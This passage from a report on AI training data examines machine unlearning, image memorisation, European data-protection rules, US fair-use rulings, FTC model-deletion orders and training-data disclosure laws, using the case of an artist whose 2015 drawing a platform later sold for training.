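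Other tests need less access. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) warns that a model can pass the standard tests and still reveal information it was supposed to forget when someone rephrases the question or asks it to play a role. Further training can also bring the information back. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) traces this to the part of the model's internal activity that unlearning usually changes most, because later training easily restores that part. Its method targets smaller components instead and substantially reduces how much information returns.

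Unlearning methods are improving, at least on the usual tests. *BLADE* (2026) presents a method that scored 0.97 out of 1 on a combined measure of forgetting the right facts and keeping the rest, while the best of seven other methods scored 0.83. Its performance still dropped after one more round of training on the forgotten facts. The drop is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than the postcode experiment, because a model that had never seen the facts would also learn something from that training.

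This matters less to the artist if the model never memorised her drawing. A model is unlikely to memorise one picture among billions, but copies increase the risk. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues took 350,000 of the most duplicated pictures in Stable Diffusion's training data, generated 500 images for each, and found near-copies of about a hundred of the originals. A drawing that many blogs have reposted is therefore harder to remove from the data, and a model is more likely to memorise it unless the developer removes duplicates before training.

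### Consent and legitimate interests in Europe

Fortune's *Europe's privacy watchdogs tell AI companies what they must do* (2024) reports that large AI developers, like Meta, have generally relied on legitimate interests instead of consent. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) accepts that this can be a valid basis for training if the company has no less intrusive way to achieve its purpose and people's rights do not outweigh its interest.

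That balance depends partly on what people could reasonably expect when a company collected their data. For the artist, the answer depends largely on which collection date is used. The platform collected her drawing in 2015, when she could not have expected anyone to train an image generator on it. The developer collected it in 2024, when people who published online were more likely to know about AI training. The earlier date seems fairer for judging the platform's decision to sell, because she dealt only with the platform and left it before 2024. According to the opinion, mentioning AI in a privacy policy does not necessarily mean that people expect their data to be used for it.

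One example in the EDPB's 2026 guidelines is more favorable to companies. In it, a person who uploads material to a freely accessible platform can reasonably expect developers to scrape it if the platform doesn't prohibit scraping and has told users it may happen. This could apply to someone who posted on Tumblr after reading the February 2024 announcement, but not to the artist, who posted nine years before the platform told anyone.

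The opt-out setting also helps the company. The EDPB's opinion lists an unconditional opt-out, offered before the company uses the data, among the measures that can tip the balance in the company's favour. It also suggests leaving a reasonable time between collecting the data and using it, so that people can object. In Europe an opt-out is therefore evidence of a safeguard, not of consent. The 2026 guidelines add that neither posting on a public page nor the absence of a robots.txt file amounts to consent.

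The guidelines are still a draft, and the EDPB took comments on them until 30 October 2026. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) welcomed their frank account of how hard it is to make a model unlearn, but complained that the requirements did not always take this into account.

### The platform's copyright licence

Under copyright law, permission has to come from the owner or someone the owner has authorised. The platform can license the artist's drawing to a developer only as far as the terms she accepted in 2015 allow, and the strangers who uploaded copies had no rights to license. A developer that gets the drawing through one of their blogs may have a contract with the platform but no permission from the owner.

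To address this risk, data contracts often require the seller to promise that it has the rights it is selling and to cover the developer's losses if it does not. This gives the developer someone to claim against, but the artist is not a party to the contract and normally cannot enforce it.

A developer doesn't always need a licence, because the EU's text and data mining exception or American fair use may cover the copying.

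### Fair-use rulings in the United States

American courts decide fair use by weighing four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the user copied, and the effect on the market for the work. If training is fair use, it makes no difference under copyright law whether the artist objected. By November 2026 courts had ruled on this in three prominent cases:

| Case | Result | How the company got the material |
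|---|---|---|
| *Bartz v. Anthropic*, district court, June 2025 | Training was fair use, but building a library of pirated books was not | Bought and scanned some books, downloaded others from pirate sites |
| *Kadrey v. Meta*, district court, June 2025 | Fair use, on the evidence the authors had presented | Downloaded books from pirate sites |
| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, appeals court, September 2026 | Not fair use | Hired a contractor that had copied from Westlaw |

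The two June 2025 rulings support developers less firmly than the results suggest. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* notes that each depended on its own facts. Contreras (2026), a law professor, took *Kadrey* to mean that training a language model is usually not fair use, and that Meta won because of "poor lawyering" on the other side. However, Morrison Foerster's *AI Trends for 2026* (2026) described judges as moving towards agreement that training a general-purpose model is highly transformative, which favours fair use because it means the works are used for a very different purpose.

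Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) reports that the *Bartz* ruling found fair use for training, but not for "building pirate libraries". Anthropic later settled with the authors for $1.5 billion, which LexisNexis describes as the largest known copyright payout in American history. A developer may therefore need to know where its copies came from even when it needs no permission to train on them.

*Ross* shows how a buyer may have to answer for its supplier's copying. Ross Intelligence was building a search engine for court decisions and paid a contractor, LegalEase, for about 25,000 training memos. The memo writers took thousands of questions from headnotes, the short summaries in Thomson Reuters' legal database, Westlaw. On appeal, Ross did not dispute that it was responsible for LegalEase's actions. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*,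 wrote for the court that Ross had used the headnotes for a very similar purpose and wanted to compete directly with Westlaw.

This was the first American appeals court ruling on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. The ruling does not settle the artist's case, because Ross's system found passages in existing decisions and generated no new text. But Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reported that lawyers expected parties in other AI cases to test the court's reasoning almost immediately.

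In the largest test so far, a New York judge is considering whether OpenAI and Microsoft's training was fair use. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reported that on 6 November the judge allowed 56 briefs from outside parties. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the publishers' claims cover 10.8 million works and that OpenAI has quoted briefs in its support, including the US government's.

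Licensing deals for posts and archives are part of that dispute. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, argues that a strong market in AI training licences already exists and that courts should count harm to it. Ballard Spahr (2025) reported that the district court in *Ross* had gone further, holding that harm to a potential market for training data was enough. On this view, every archive a platform sells helps owners show that unlicensed training costs them money.

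In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, Sag (2026) replies that companies may buy licences to get access or avoid lawsuits, so the deals do not prove that a broader market exists. He also argues that licensing everything on the internet would be impossible. His point about access fits platform archives quite well, since a buyer of public posts pays partly for a complete and orderly copy. His point about scale is weaker for these deals, since one contract can cover millions of accounts, but it can do so only because the platform did not ask each user.

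Even if the courts reject fair use, the artist may get little, because few people register the drawings they post on a blog. American authors must normally register a work before they can sue over it, and they can claim statutory damages only if they registered early enough.

### Orders to delete a model

The FTC has sometimes made companies delete models as well as data. Its best-known case concerned Everalbum, which ran the photo storage app Ever. In 2017 Everalbum added face recognition and turned it on by default, and most users could not turn it off until April 2019. For part of that time, according to the FTC, the company told users that it would not apply face recognition unless they turned it on. It also used millions of faces from users' photos to develop technology for business customers, and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts.

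Under the 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete those people's photos, the face data it created without users' express consent, and any models or algorithms it developed with users' photos or videos. FTC commissioner Rohit Chopra called this "an important course correction", because the agency had let earlier offenders keep such algorithms. In 2022 the FTC imposed a similar requirement on WW, formerly Weight Watchers, over data from children.

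Everalbum allegedly lied about its default, so the case is less useful against a platform that describes its default accurately. The FTC also does not always seek deletion, and did not in its 2026 OkCupid settlement.

European regulators can order a company to delete data or, if necessary, a whole model. Under the EDPB's 2024 opinion, any such order must be proportionate, and regulators may consider whether the developer could fix the problem another way, such as by retraining. It would be hard to justify deleting a widely used model over one drawing, but easier to justify deleting a specialised model built mostly from unlawful data.

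The opinion also covers what happens when someone goes on using a model that a developer trained unlawfully:

| Situation | Effect on later use |
|---|---|
| The same company uses the model, which still contains personal data | Regulators decide case by case, and an order to delete the data would also prevent its later use |
| Another company uses the model, which still contains personal data | That company should have checked where the data came from and whether a regulator or court had found a breach |
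| The developer has made the model anonymous | If using it involves no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to that use and the earlier breach should not affect it |

The last row gives developers a good reason to remove personal data from their models. It also lets a company keep what it gained from unlawful training, although regulators can still fine it. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance that anyone could extract personal data from it by means they are reasonably likely to use. For a model with published weights, those means might well include the method that Hu and colleagues used to recover postcodes.

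### What developers must disclose

New disclosure rules give the public some information about training data, but the artist could not use it to find her drawing. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content. The duty began in August 2025, and providers of models already on the market then have until August 2027. Providers fill in a European Commission template with the main public data sets, the periods in which their crawlers collected data, and the most heavily scraped web domains, normally the top 10 percent by amount of content. They also state whether they used data from their own users.

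For material licensed from rights holders, the template requires a provider to state only whether it has such licences and what types of content they cover. A provider may therefore have to name a blogging platform that it crawled heavily but not one that sold it an archive under such a licence. This protects commercial secrets, but it gives the public less detail about licensed data, which is supposed to have the better provenance.

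California's law on training data, AB 2013, took effect in January 2026. It applies to generative AI systems available to Californians that developers have released or substantially changed since the start of 2022. Developers must publish a general summary of their data sets, including the sources or owners, whether they bought or licensed the data, whether it includes copyrighted works or personal information, and when they collected and first used it. The summary gives the source, date and some information about rights only for whole data sets. Neither law requires a record of permission for each work or a list of withdrawals.

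For scraped data, the EDPB's draft guidelines recommend, as good practice, a searchable list of the web pages a company scraped, with the date or period of collection. This would be more useful to the artist because she could look up her blog, though she would still have to find the reposts herself.

### The case for a licensed archive

A platform's archive has advantages over a crawl. It can include the account and date for every post, while a crawler may have only the page's address and the day it was copied. The platform can leave out people who objected before the export and tell the buyer about those who object later. If it includes private posts by mistake, users and regulators know which company to hold responsible. A developer that buys a scraped collection from a broker may get none of these advantages.

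Developers can also reasonably answer the complaint that nobody opted in by pointing out that the law does not require consent if training is fair use or if the company has a valid legitimate interest under the GDPR. The Cologne court accepted the legitimate interest argument for Meta. But a developer that relies on either argument should describe its legal basis accurately and not also advertise that users consented.

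These advantages depend on what the platform sends with the posts. Even under an opt-out rule, it could meet most of the criticism by including the original poster's account, the version of the terms in force when each post appeared, the date of the last login and a permanent identifier for later deletion requests.

### What an opt-out setting can show

Lawful use, contractual permission and informed consent are separate questions, and an opt-out setting provides different evidence about each:

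| Question | What would establish it | What an opt-out setting can show |
|---|---|---|
| Was the use lawful? | A legal basis, an exception such as fair use, or permission where the law requires it | In Europe, that people had a chance to object, which counts in the company's favour; under US fair use, very little |
| Did the developer have contractual permission? | A grant that covers training, from someone entitled to give it | That the account holder had not objected by a certain date; the terms must show what they granted, and ownership needs separate proof |
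| Did the person give informed consent? | Evidence that the person knew about the use and agreed to it | Nothing, if all the person did was leave the setting alone |

The setting is reliable evidence of refusal, because a person who turns it on has made a choice. It could also be some evidence of agreement if the platform recorded that a user had opened the page, seen a clear explanation and decided to leave sharing on. Few users are likely to have done that. An opt-in record would be better evidence of agreement for most people, although the bank overdraft case shows that people can click "yes" without understanding the question.

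The platform could accurately tell the developer that the account holder had posted the drawing in 2015, had not logged in since 2018 and had not objected when the platform exported the archive in 2024, but it could not accurately say that the artist had consented.
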